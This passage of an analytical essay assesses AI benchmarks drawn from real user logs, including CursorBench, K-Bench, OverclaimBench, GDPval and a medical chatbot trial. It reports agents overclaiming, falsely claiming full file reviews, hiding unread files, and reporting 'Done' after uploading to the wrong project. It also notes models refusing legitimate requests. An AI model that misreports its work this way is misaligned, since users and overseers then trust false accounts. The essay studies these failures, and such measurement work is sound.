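Rewriting a request for a bug fix may make the task much easier, even though it is still a bug fix. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured this effect on 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by rewording the instructions to resemble real prompts while leaving the code and tests unchanged. Of the real prompts they studied, 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context, compared with 7% of the benchmarks' instructions.

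The seven models' average success rate was 6.4 percentage points lower with the sparser wording. A casual tone made little difference by itself, but missing information mattered. In bug reports, stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate by about eight points. Including steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

RealClawBench's rewriting could have a similar effect in the opposite direction. Its rules forbid hints about the solution, but a fair instruction has to state whatever the verifier will check, and users often leave those details out. For example, the employee who wanted a video about the chain rule may not have typed seven scene names and a file path. The close match in messages and tool calls doesn't rule out this effect if those figures describe the original sessions and not what agents do with the rewritten tasks.

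A strict verifier can make a task harder than the original request, so it is unclear whether the finished tasks are easier or harder overall. One could check by running the agent from the original sessions on the finished tasks and comparing its success rate with how often it succeeded for the users. Harvest avoids the effects of rewriting by keeping the original prompts, but its other filters still favour clear, self-contained requests.

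### Renewing the tasks

Both projects replace or add tasks over time. Harvest does so partly because later edits to the codebase make old changes harder to reverse. RealClawBench publishes each set of tasks as a separate, fixed version, so researchers can still run older versions.

New tasks limit contamination because, like new AIME papers, they appear after a model's training data was collected. This is especially useful for RealClawBench, whose tasks are public. New tasks protect less against overfitting, as on Chatbot Arena, because the same developers will probably ask for similar things next month.

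The drawback is that scores from different dates are hard to compare. The best score on the first version of Meta's benchmark was 72.2%, well above Harvest's 58.2%. The score fell because the tasks and filters changed, not because models got worse. Even with the same filters, scores vary by chance depending on which tasks are chosen. For a model that solves 58% of 132 tasks, the standard error is about 4.3 points. If Meta replaced all 132 tasks, that variation could move the model's score by up to about 12 points.

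Jha and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect Harvest's main purpose, since Meta runs all the models it compares on the same set of tasks. To track progress over time, they suggest using tasks that remain in the benchmark from one renewal to the next. But those are the oldest tasks, which newer models are most likely to have seen. They also come disproportionately from parts of the codebase that developers have since left alone, because REAP can still reverse the changes there. It would be safer to rerun an older model on the new tasks, as long as its developer still offers it.

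## CursorBench and the JetBrains sessions: how far one product's logs generalise

Meta keeps Harvest private and uses it to compare models for its own developers. Cursor publishes the scores from its similar test, CursorBench, and outsiders quote them when arguing about which model is best at programming. Such arguments assume that requests to Cursor resemble requests to other coding agents.

### How Cursor builds its tasks

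Cursor builds its tasks from committed code, meaning changes that a developer has saved to a project's history. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that a tool called Cursor Blame traces this code back to the agent request that produced it. The request becomes the task, and the committed change provides a solution. Cursor replaces the tasks every two to three months. The requests seem to come largely from Cursor's own engineers. Sasha Rush, a researcher at the company, wrote that they record the questions they actually ask the model and the changes they then submit. Their code is private, which limits contamination, but they know the agent unusually well and work on the same product.

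Cursor keeps the requests short and vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor recreates the codebase for each task, runs the agent exactly as its product would, and combines the results of several runs. An agentic LLM judge grades the work and can accept more than one correct solution. CursorBench can therefore include planning and code review, which Harvest's automatic tests can't score. But Cursor's published tables don't show how often the judge agrees with people.

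Cursor Blame starts from committed code, so, like Harvest, it is biased towards work that developers kept. SWE-chat's users kept only about 60% of the code that agents wrote. Explanations produce no code, so Cursor must find its tasks on understanding a codebase another way.

### Results on version 4.0

The table below gives each model's best score on version 4.0. The top four scores come from a 16 November 2026 snapshot in LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), which lists 4.0 as no longer current. The others come from Cursor's own table as of 8 November.

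| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60.4% | $9.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 60.0% | $32.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 57.8% | $13.43 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (extra high) | 57.8% | $5.86 |
| Grok 4.7 (extra high) | 46.3% | $6.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 41.7% | $8.23 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 27.7% | $0.68 |

The 8 November table had no GPT-6 model, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 in September. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but it doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't work out which differences are too small to matter. If there were 200 tasks, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place.

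Scores from versions 3 and 4 come from different sets of tasks. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixes. Cursor added codebase understanding, planning and code review in 3.1, then instruction following and advanced tool use in 3.2. Version 4.0 introduced longer problems, including investigations and managing running jobs. The version 3.1 scores below come from Cursor's July table, and the version 3.2 scores come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

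| Model and effort setting | Version 3 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% (3.1) | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (max) | 61.2% (3.1) | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (medium) | 54.9% (3.1) | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.6 (extra high) | 70.8% (3.2) | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 70.0% (3.2) | 46.6% |

The harder tasks in version 4.0 lowered the models' scores and also changed their ranking. Composer 2.5 beat Sonnet 5 at every effort setting on version 3.1, but on version 4.0 it is level with Sonnet 5 at medium effort and behind it at higher settings. Grok 4.6 went from just ahead of Opus 5 to five points behind. Even within one company's logs, the choice of sessions affects which model looks better.

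### Cursor's comparison with live use

Cursor built CursorBench because public benchmark scores had stopped matching how developers received new models. Cursor's "How we compare model quality in Cursor", published on 11 March 2026, argues that the test agrees with live measures of user experience better than public benchmarks do. If it does, that would be evidence of predictive validity, which few benchmarks have.

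The main evidence is a chart that compares CursorBench scores with a live measure on which lower is better. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* reads CursorBench scores for nine models from the chart, but live scores for only four. Some of the readings are too unreliable to calculate a correlation from. For example, the article gives GLM-5 a score of 49.3%, while Cursor's technical report gives 42.7%. The article doesn't explain what the live measure counts, how many sessions it covers, or whether Cursor assigned models to users at random. It reports that commenters on Hacker News complained they could not find out what CursorBench measures or how. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, is more favourable, arguing that Cursor's charts expose assumptions built into every public coding benchmark.

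Nine models would be too few to estimate the correlation between test and live scores precisely. If the correlation were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.96, so a public benchmark with a correlation of 0.5 on the same models would not be clearly worse.

Random assignment matters because users who can choose a model may save their hardest problems for the strongest one. That model could then fail more often than a weaker one that is given easier work. Measures taken from live use may also reflect speed and price, which affect how people feel about a tool but not whether its code is correct.

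Part of any agreement between CursorBench and the live measure would also come from the harness. Cursor runs CursorBench in the same harness as its product, while many public scores come from other harnesses. This makes CursorBench more useful to Cursor's customers, but it doesn't show that tasks from logs predict better than curated ones. Cursor already runs SWE-bench Multilingual in its own harness, so it could compare those scores with the live measure to separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks.

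Even an evaluation that perfectly matched user experience would not show whether the agent helped. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers used Cursor with the Claude models of the time. The developers felt about 20% faster but were 19% slower. METR's 2026 follow-up no longer found a statistically significant slowdown, and today's agents are far stronger. But the first result shows that users can misjudge whether a tool saves them time.

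### Cursor's interest in the results

Cursor sells its own models and ranks them against its suppliers' models. It built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that, in Cursor's harness, Composer 2 scored higher than Kimi by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor trained the model with tools like those in its product, and says CursorBench helped it match the training to its users' work.

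The larger gain on CursorBench could mean that training made the model better for Cursor's users, or that the model overfitted to the test's kind of task. A test that guides training is a weaker independent check, even if no test item enters the training data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a similar pattern for Composer 2.5, which came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent benchmarks but led on CursorBench when all three used Cursor's default settings. At their highest effort settings, the other two scored about a point higher than Composer on CursorBench 3.1.

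Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, ranks near the bottom in CursorBench 4.0, which is evidence against the suspicion that Cursor designs the test to favour it. Anthropic calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model, but Anthropic has an interest too, since several of its models rank near the top.

According to LLMReference, Cursor has disclosed that Grok 4.5, which appeared in the version 3.2 results, had an advantage from its training data. LLMReference advises readers not to treat Grok 4.5's scores as neutral evidence. Grok 4.5 isn't in the 4.0 table, but Grok 4.6 and 4.7 are, and it is unclear whether they have a similar advantage. LLMReference also notes that Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score to better prompts and an improved harness, so comparing Fable 5.2 with models Cursor tested earlier may exaggerate the difference between the models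 themselves.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the test, because the tasks are private. Epoch AI includes CursorBench in its collection of benchmark results, but copies the scores from Cursor's table.

### What JetBrains users ask for

JetBrains, another maker of code editors, has studied its own users' requests. Slinko and colleagues classified about 14,000 user messages from 4,782 agent sessions. A language model gave each message one of 16 labels, such as bug fix, planning or code review. When three models labelled the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of labels on average. The researchers had no human labels to check accuracy against, so small differences between categories mean little.

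The JetBrains messages differ from issue-based benchmarks by much more than that uncertainty. Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but only 44.8% of the JetBrains messages. Developers also asked the agent to plan changes, review code and run commands. In sessions with at least three messages, developers used 6.1% of messages to ask how the project's code worked and another 9.7% to ask general programming questions.

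Users also switched between types of request. A user might request a feature, then ask about existing behaviour, then request a plan and a review. First messages averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, perhaps because users relied on what they had already told the agent.

Slinko and colleagues applied the same labels to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections:

| Collection | Sessions with three or more user messages | Main difference in requests |
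|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | 33% | – |
| SpecStory | 52% | Closest to JetBrains, but with more planning |
| DataClaw | 59% | Mostly short instructions to run something |
| SWE-chat | 70% | Mostly running commands and planning |

These collections come from different products, and people chose to share many of the sessions, so the table can't show which of these two factors causes the differences. It does show that a benchmark matched to SWE-chat would misrepresent JetBrains users. CursorBench may misrepresent them too, because its tasks come from a narrower group of developers than any of these collections. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix of requests is realistic for everyone, and that builders should specify their intended users and measure what those users do.

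The study does not show how much this matters for choosing a model, because it compares what people ask and not how models rank on each group's requests.

### Reshaping an existing benchmark to match a log

Slinko and colleagues changed how SWE-bench Pro presents its tasks instead of building new tasks from the sessions. They kept the code and the tests but split each issue into a series of messages and added questions about the codebase. This way, they didn't have to write a verifier for every logged request.

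They measure the match with the *TaskFlow Alignment Score*, which uses the same kind of divergence as RealClawBench. For each of three features, namely session length (L), task types (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R), they calculate S = 1 − JSD, where JSD is the divergence between the benchmark and the log. The overall score is

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

A score of 100 means all three features match exactly. Splitting every issue into three messages gave components of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for a score of 59.6. Adding questions and choosing their positions to maximise the score raised it to 77.8.

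The formula multiplies the components, so a complete mismatch on one feature makes the whole score zero. The original SWE-bench Pro scores zero because its tasks have one message each, while the target includes only sessions with at least three. Half of all JetBrains sessions also have a single message, so the original benchmark would score above zero if the target included every session.

The pilot used 700 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and ran four models three times in each format. Splitting the issues roughly doubled the cost because the agents did more work, but it didn't consistently raise or lower the share of tasks they solved. Most of the differences were about as large as the variation between runs, and Slinko and colleagues did not test them for significance.

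In the RealSWE study, vaguer instructions did lower success rates, but they left out information, whereas the JetBrains split had to preserve every requirement. Together, the results suggest that leaving out information makes tasks harder, while giving it in stages mainly makes them more expensive. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different models and tasks.

The original tests could not measure how well models answer questions about code. On 255 tasks with added questions, an LLM judge marked between 69.8% and 83.0% of each model's answers correct. Each question had to have an answer that a program could demonstrate from the code, which excluded questions such as why a developer chose a particular design.

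Slinko and colleagues fix all the messages in advance, so every model receives the same ones. A real user, however, reacts to what the agent does, often by correcting or interrupting it, as the SWE-chat sessions show. Other benchmarks use a language model to play the user, but the score then depends on how well that model imitates a real one.

A test that closely matches a log also leaves out rare requests. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate tests for rare but consequential requests, such as commands that could destroy data.

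### GDPval and growth in business use

Coding logs cover one kind of work. OpenAI has compared a broader, curated benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), with what business users do. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes the material that an employee would normally have to find or ask for.

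OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines users of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November. Total requests per user rose 1.4-fold, so these models' share of all requests grew about 2.5-fold.

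Mokski and Sarkar then tested whether this share grew faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more at the department's work, as measured by GDPval. Across 19 departments, the correlation between the GDPval gain and the proportional growth in use was 0.34. They conclude that benchmarks may help forecast use but miss other influences on it.

A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34²). With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Because growth is measured relative to each department's starting share, departments that started low could also appear to respond more strongly. A rise from 4% to 8% counts as 100% growth, while a larger rise from 20% to 30% counts as only 50%.

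Even a high correlation would not show that GDPval measures the quality of work, because usage also depends on price, speed and whether an employer makes a model the default, raises its usage limits or trains staff to use it. Bad answers can even increase usage, since a user may have to ask three times for something a better model might have answered the first time. Employees may also keep using a model whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

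OpenAI could test the link more directly by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and having reviewers grade the finished work without knowing which teams had used it. This would compare the quality of the work rather than how often people used the model.

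## K-Bench: grading scientists' requests that have no answer key

Some requests have no written answer for a program to check against, for example when a scientist asks an agent whether three papers support the same conclusion. K-Bench 01, from August 2026, uses such requests unaltered and has LLM judges grade the work. K-Dense, which sells an AI research agent called K-Dense Web, built the test from its own customers' requests and designed the rubric. Brueckner and colleagues all work for K-Dense.

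### From 18,000 sessions to 178 tasks

K-Dense Web had logged about 18,000 sessions since its release in December 2025. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 at random and kept the 178 that all nine models in the test would attempt. From each session they took only the first message, word for word, and any attached files. About 70% of the tasks have an attachment. The median request is about one sentence long in the shortest quarter of the tasks and about a thousand words long in the longest quarter.

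K-Bench keeps 89% of its original sample, so it is much closer to its source traffic than the heavily filtered RealClawBench and WildBench are to theirs. It represents science in general less well, because its users had all chosen to try an AI research agent.

Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 1,602 runs. Every run used an identical sandbox (an isolated computer environment), the same general-purpose harness, and web access. The models did not have K-Dense Web's scientific databases or its written instructions for scientific work, so the scores measure the models rather than the company's product.

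### How the judges grade a run

K-Dense does not publish its users' requests, but Brueckner and colleagues give an illustrative one. A scientist uploads a table from an RNA sequencing experiment showing how active each gene was in each sample, and asks which genes differ in activity and whether the batch effect is real. A batch effect is a difference caused by how or when a laboratory processed the samples rather than by their biology.

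An agent might load the table, run a statistical test, save a list of genes and write a summary. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max) then grade the run separately. Each judge receives the request, the agent's final answer, a record of every tool call and error, and read-only access to the files the agent left. The judges are agents themselves, and they opened an average of four files per run. In this example, a judge could check whether the genes named in the summary match the saved list, and whether the agent tested for a batch effect.

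The judge gives a score from 0 to 10 on each of eight dimensions: task fulfilment, scientific accuracy, reasoning, tool use, data handling, quality of the output files, communication and honesty. The rubric describes what a 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 mean for each dimension. For scientific accuracy, an 8 allows minor imprecision that would not change the conclusions, while a 3 means a serious error such as using the wrong statistical method. The judge can mark data handling or file quality as not applicable.

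Each judge also gives an overall score based on what mattered most for that request, not an average of the eight. An overall score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judge then decides whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up, and selects any of 16 failure tags that apply. If the agent compared the genes correctly but claimed to have ruled out a batch effect that it never tested for, it could score well on tool use but should lose points for task fulfilment and honesty. It should also receive the tag "overclaiming", which covers answers that overstate the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

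### The scores

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mean overall score, 8.04. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.80 to 8.23, so the result doesn't show that the model reached the threshold of 8.

| Model | Mean overall score | Assessments tagged as overclaiming | Runs that left no file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.04 | 6.4% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.61 | 32.6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.46 | 9.7% | 47.8% |
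| Kimi K3 | 7.17 | 31.8% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.96 | 27.5% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.84 | 68.2% | 41.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 4.27 | 34.6% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.86 | 44.2% | 73.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.78 | 27.3% | 74.7% |

A majority of the judges considered 40.1% of runs fully successful. No model met that standard on 22 of the 178 tasks. Scores varied little by scientific field, but all nine models did worse on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest. The three weakest models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower when requests had attached files, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with or without them.

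Some of the low scores came from runs that stopped early, usually because the model filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. This happened in more than half of the runs by Muse Spark and Nemotron, and no run that stopped early succeeded. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same size window as Muse Spark and never ran out, so window size alone doesn't explain the problem.

### What an answer key would miss

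The models averaged 6.22 for scientific accuracy and 7.33 for communication, and every model scored higher on communication. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the models present their work better than they do it. This conclusion assumes that a point represents the same difference in quality on both scales, which nobody has tested. The judges also disagreed most about accuracy, where two judges' scores for the same run differed by 1.47 points on average, more than the 1.11-point gap between the average accuracy and communication scores.

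For questions with a known answer, an answer key would measure accuracy better than these judges can. But it would miss most overclaiming, because an agent can report the right genes and still claim to have run checks it never ran. Work reports by coding agents contain similar errors. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted updated did not change. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the inaccurate claims in that study.

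K-Bench's judges tagged overclaiming in 31.4% of their 4,806 assessments, more than any other failure. The paper's three honesty tags (overclaiming, fabricated results and fabricated citations) cover 32.3% of assessments. K-Dense's *Introducing K-Bench 01* reports honesty-related failures in 40% of runs. That figure seems to include runs in which the agent stopped with major work left, which need not involve a false claim.

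A test that compares only the final answer with a key would also miss absent files. In K-Bench, 47.9% of runs ended without a file, but not all of them failed, because many requests need only a written reply. A majority of judges rated the run fully successful in 37.5% of these cases, and judges marked file quality as not applicable in 35.6% of all assessments. The tag for missing files, which judges applied in 22.6% of assessments, is a better measure of the problem. Verifiers like those in RealClawBench can also detect a missing file, but only if someone has specified which file to look for.

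### Whether the overclaiming rates hold up

The judges often disagreed about which runs overclaimed. Of all runs, 54.4% received the overclaiming tag from at least one judge, 26.9% from at least two, and 12.9% from all three. That works out to an agreement score of about 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 31.4% overclaiming rate therefore depends heavily on who is judging.

A more mechanical test, OverclaimBench, gives a different picture of the same models (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). Agents are asked to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. A program checks the tool records to see which files the agent opened. An LLM judge then reads the agent's report and decides whether the agent claimed a complete review, admitted that it left some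 files unread, or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | K-Bench: assessments tagged as overclaiming | OverclaimBench: runs that falsely claimed a full review | OverclaimBench: incomplete reviews that hid the gap or denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.4% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.7% | 44% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.6% | 36% | 59% |

The two OpenAI models appear far more honest than Claude Opus 5 in K-Bench, but in OverclaimBench they falsely claim a full review at least about as often as Claude and are much less likely to admit that a review is incomplete. The tests use different tasks and harnesses, and Smyth and colleagues made OverclaimBench demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. OverclaimBench also has only five scenarios, and its judge is an older Claude model that could favour Claude's way of writing. The two sets of results suggest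 that a model's overclaiming rate on one kind of work poorly predicts its rate on another.

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. A user who believed the false claim would have had little reason to look for the missed defects.

### The judges agree on order but not on level

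K-Bench's three judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order, with an agreement score of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. Much of that agreement comes from the weaker models, because all three judges put the same four at the bottom in the same order. Agreement on the top five alone is about 0.73, calculated from the published means.

The judges' scores differed more on how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores averaged 5.37, Grok 4.5's averaged 6.24 and Qwen3.8 Max's averaged 6.38. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of runs fully successful, while Qwen3.8 Max rated 48.9% fully successful. Two of the nine models reach the threshold of 8 under either Grok 4.5's or Qwen3.8 Max's scores, but none does under GPT-5.6 Sol's.

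A majority vote doesn't resolve this. In 335 runs, two judges accepted the work and one rejected it, and in 311 of those the dissenter was GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported 40.1% success rate therefore mostly reflects the standards of the two more lenient judges.

### Judges that grade their own work

Each K-Bench judge scores one run at a time, which avoids LLM judges' bias towards whichever answer comes first. But judges can also favour their own writing, and two of the three K-Bench judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, are among the models being tested. K-Dense removed names and costs from everything the judges saw but could not remove a model's style.

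Brueckner and colleagues measured the remaining bias by comparing how far each judge scored itself above the other models with how far the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.06 on average, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol 8.10 and the remaining models 6.09, a gap of 2.01. The difference of 0.83 is GPT-5.6 Sol's bias toward its own work, about twice its lead over Claude Opus 5. The same calculation for Grok 4.5 gives only 0.11.

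The 0.83 may be an underestimate, because the weakest models scored so low with every judge that GPT-5.6 Sol had little room to score them lower. It scored Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 between 1.2 and 1.8 points below the other judges' average, but itself only 0.2 points below and GPT-5.6 Luna, also an OpenAI model, 0.4 points below. GPT-5.6 Sol might have detected real faults that OpenAI's models avoid, and K-Bench can't distinguish this from favouritism.

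Excluding the scores that GPT-5.6 Sol gave, Claude Opus 5 averages 8.22 and GPT-5.6 Sol 8.11, which is too close to establish a winner. GPT-5.6 Luna also drops from third place to fourth, behind Kimi K3. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that researchers contributed from their own work, offers an outside comparison. Claude Opus 5 completed 30.0% of those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, Kimi K3 7.1% and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.3%. The four models rank in the same order as they do on K-Bench without the scores GPT-5.6 Sol gave, but Terminal-Bench-Science has few tasks and the models did not all use the same harness.

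### How much three judges add

Three judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. The models judged which of two answers was better, and the researchers already knew the correct choice. The models chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

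If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula describes how much shared errors reduce the statistical value of extra votes, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues also found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company, so using judges from three companies, as K-Dense did, may add less independence than expected.

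Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. The panel was worth about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority in 90.9% of cases, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have matched it almost every time.

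Neither study tested judges on agents' scientific work, so the exact figures may not apply to K-Bench. But the studies show that the three judges' similar rankings could partly reflect shared mistakes. If all three overrate a confident report that uses a plausible but unsuitable statistical method, comparing their rankings won't reveal the error.

### No human has scored the runs

A panel of scientists could reveal such errors, but no human graded any K-Bench run. Nobody knows whether scientists would accept work that the judges score 8, or work they score 6. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as these judges' assessment of how well the work satisfies the rubric. They also have no scores for human experts on the same tasks, so K-Bench can't show how far the models are from expert work.

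Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. K-Dense could do this by asking scientists to grade a random sample of the existing runs, including some that all three judges accepted. Scientists would cost much more per run than the LLM judges, which graded all 1,602 runs for about $1,000.

Other builders get a firmer grading standard by giving up random sampling from logs. In OpenAI's LifeSciBench, experts write a separate rubric for each problem, as physicians do for some medical benchmarks. K-Bench applies one general rubric to every request because its builders did not know in advance which requests would be sampled. They could still have asked experts to write rubrics after sampling, but they would have had to pay experts in every field that came up.

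Records of real work can sometimes provide an answer too. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records a laboratory had when it made a decision and asked what to do next. They graded each reply against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Using a real decision makes grading more concrete, although the laboratory's choice may not be the only good one, or even the best.

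### What K-Bench leaves out

Brueckner and colleagues dropped 22 of the 200 sampled sessions because at least one model refused the request. This lets them compare all nine models on the same tasks, but it removes the requests closest to the companies' safety limits. One overcautious refusal could exclude a legitimate request that the other eight models would have handled well. They could have reported the refusals in a separate table without affecting the main comparison.

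Losing the follow-up messages matters more. K-Dense Web recorded about 75,000 interactions in its 18,000 sessions, or roughly four per session. A scientist who gives an incomplete request can normally answer the agent's questions, but in K-Bench the agent has to guess. An agent that asked a sensible question would probably score badly, because the rubric rewards what it delivers.

Those later messages could also have helped to check the judges, since they may show what a user meant by a vague request or whether the user complained about the original agent's work. Brueckner and colleagues could have had the judges grade the original answers and compared the grades with the users' reactions. Users can overlook errors, so this evidence would be imperfect, but it would give K-Bench some test of predictive validity, which it currently lacks.

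K-Bench also tests each model only once on each task. Its confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for how much a model's work would vary if it tried the same task again.

K-Dense has a commercial interest in the findings. Its announcement presents its products as a remedy for overclaiming, but K-Bench did not test them on these requests. Extra instructions don't always help. In a later experiment listed in K-Dense's *Publications*, giving a Gemini model a detailed professional profile lowered its success rate on bioinformatics problems from 56.7% to 46.7%, partly because it ran out of time or tokens more often. To its credit, K-Dense published that result and acknowledges in *Benchmarks* that grading its own tests is a conflict of interest.

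Outsiders can't repeat K-Bench, because K-Dense keeps the requests, the attachments and the agents' work private. This protects users' material and reduces the risk of contamination. Brueckner and colleagues have published the rubric and promise to release the scores without identifying details. Readers could then check the calculations, but they could not check whether the judges were right about a particular run or test a newer model on the same tasks.

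## Medical advice: exam scores, a trial with real users and clinicians' own chats

K-Bench uses only a scientist's first message, so it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. In medicine, a randomised trial has tested whole conversations between chatbots and members of the public. Many people now have such conversations. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well chatbots advise patients on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

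### Exam questions

Many early medical benchmarks took multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. MedQA, for example, uses questions from medical licensing exams. In 2025 Ethan Goh, a doctor at Stanford, wrote that models were already scoring close to 100% on such tests (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). In September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

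Other tests of medical knowledge have reached the same point. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares current models on medical benchmarks, first ran eight models on eight candidate tests. It counted a test as saturated if the top three models each scored at least 85 out of 100, and three tests of medical knowledge met that criterion.

### The Oxford trial

Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether this knowledge helps the public. They released the first version of their study in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

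Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK to match the demographics of the adult population, and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources. People in this control group could use resources such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

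The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports the results for each model, and Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026) gives the upper limits for participants:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
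| Participants using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, so people did better without the models. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 325 people, and a gap of 12.5 points is too large to be due to chance. Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

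The two columns show different problems. The models almost always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, but most of that knowledge did not reach the participants. The models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who received and followed their advice would still have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten.

### Where the information was lost

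Participants often didn't know which details the model needed. In one conversation, Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant had not mentioned where the pain was.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes two participants who reported the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model. One wrote of the "worst headache ever" and was correctly told to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room. Doctors recognise the first phrase as a warning sign, but a layperson has no reason to think the wording matters.

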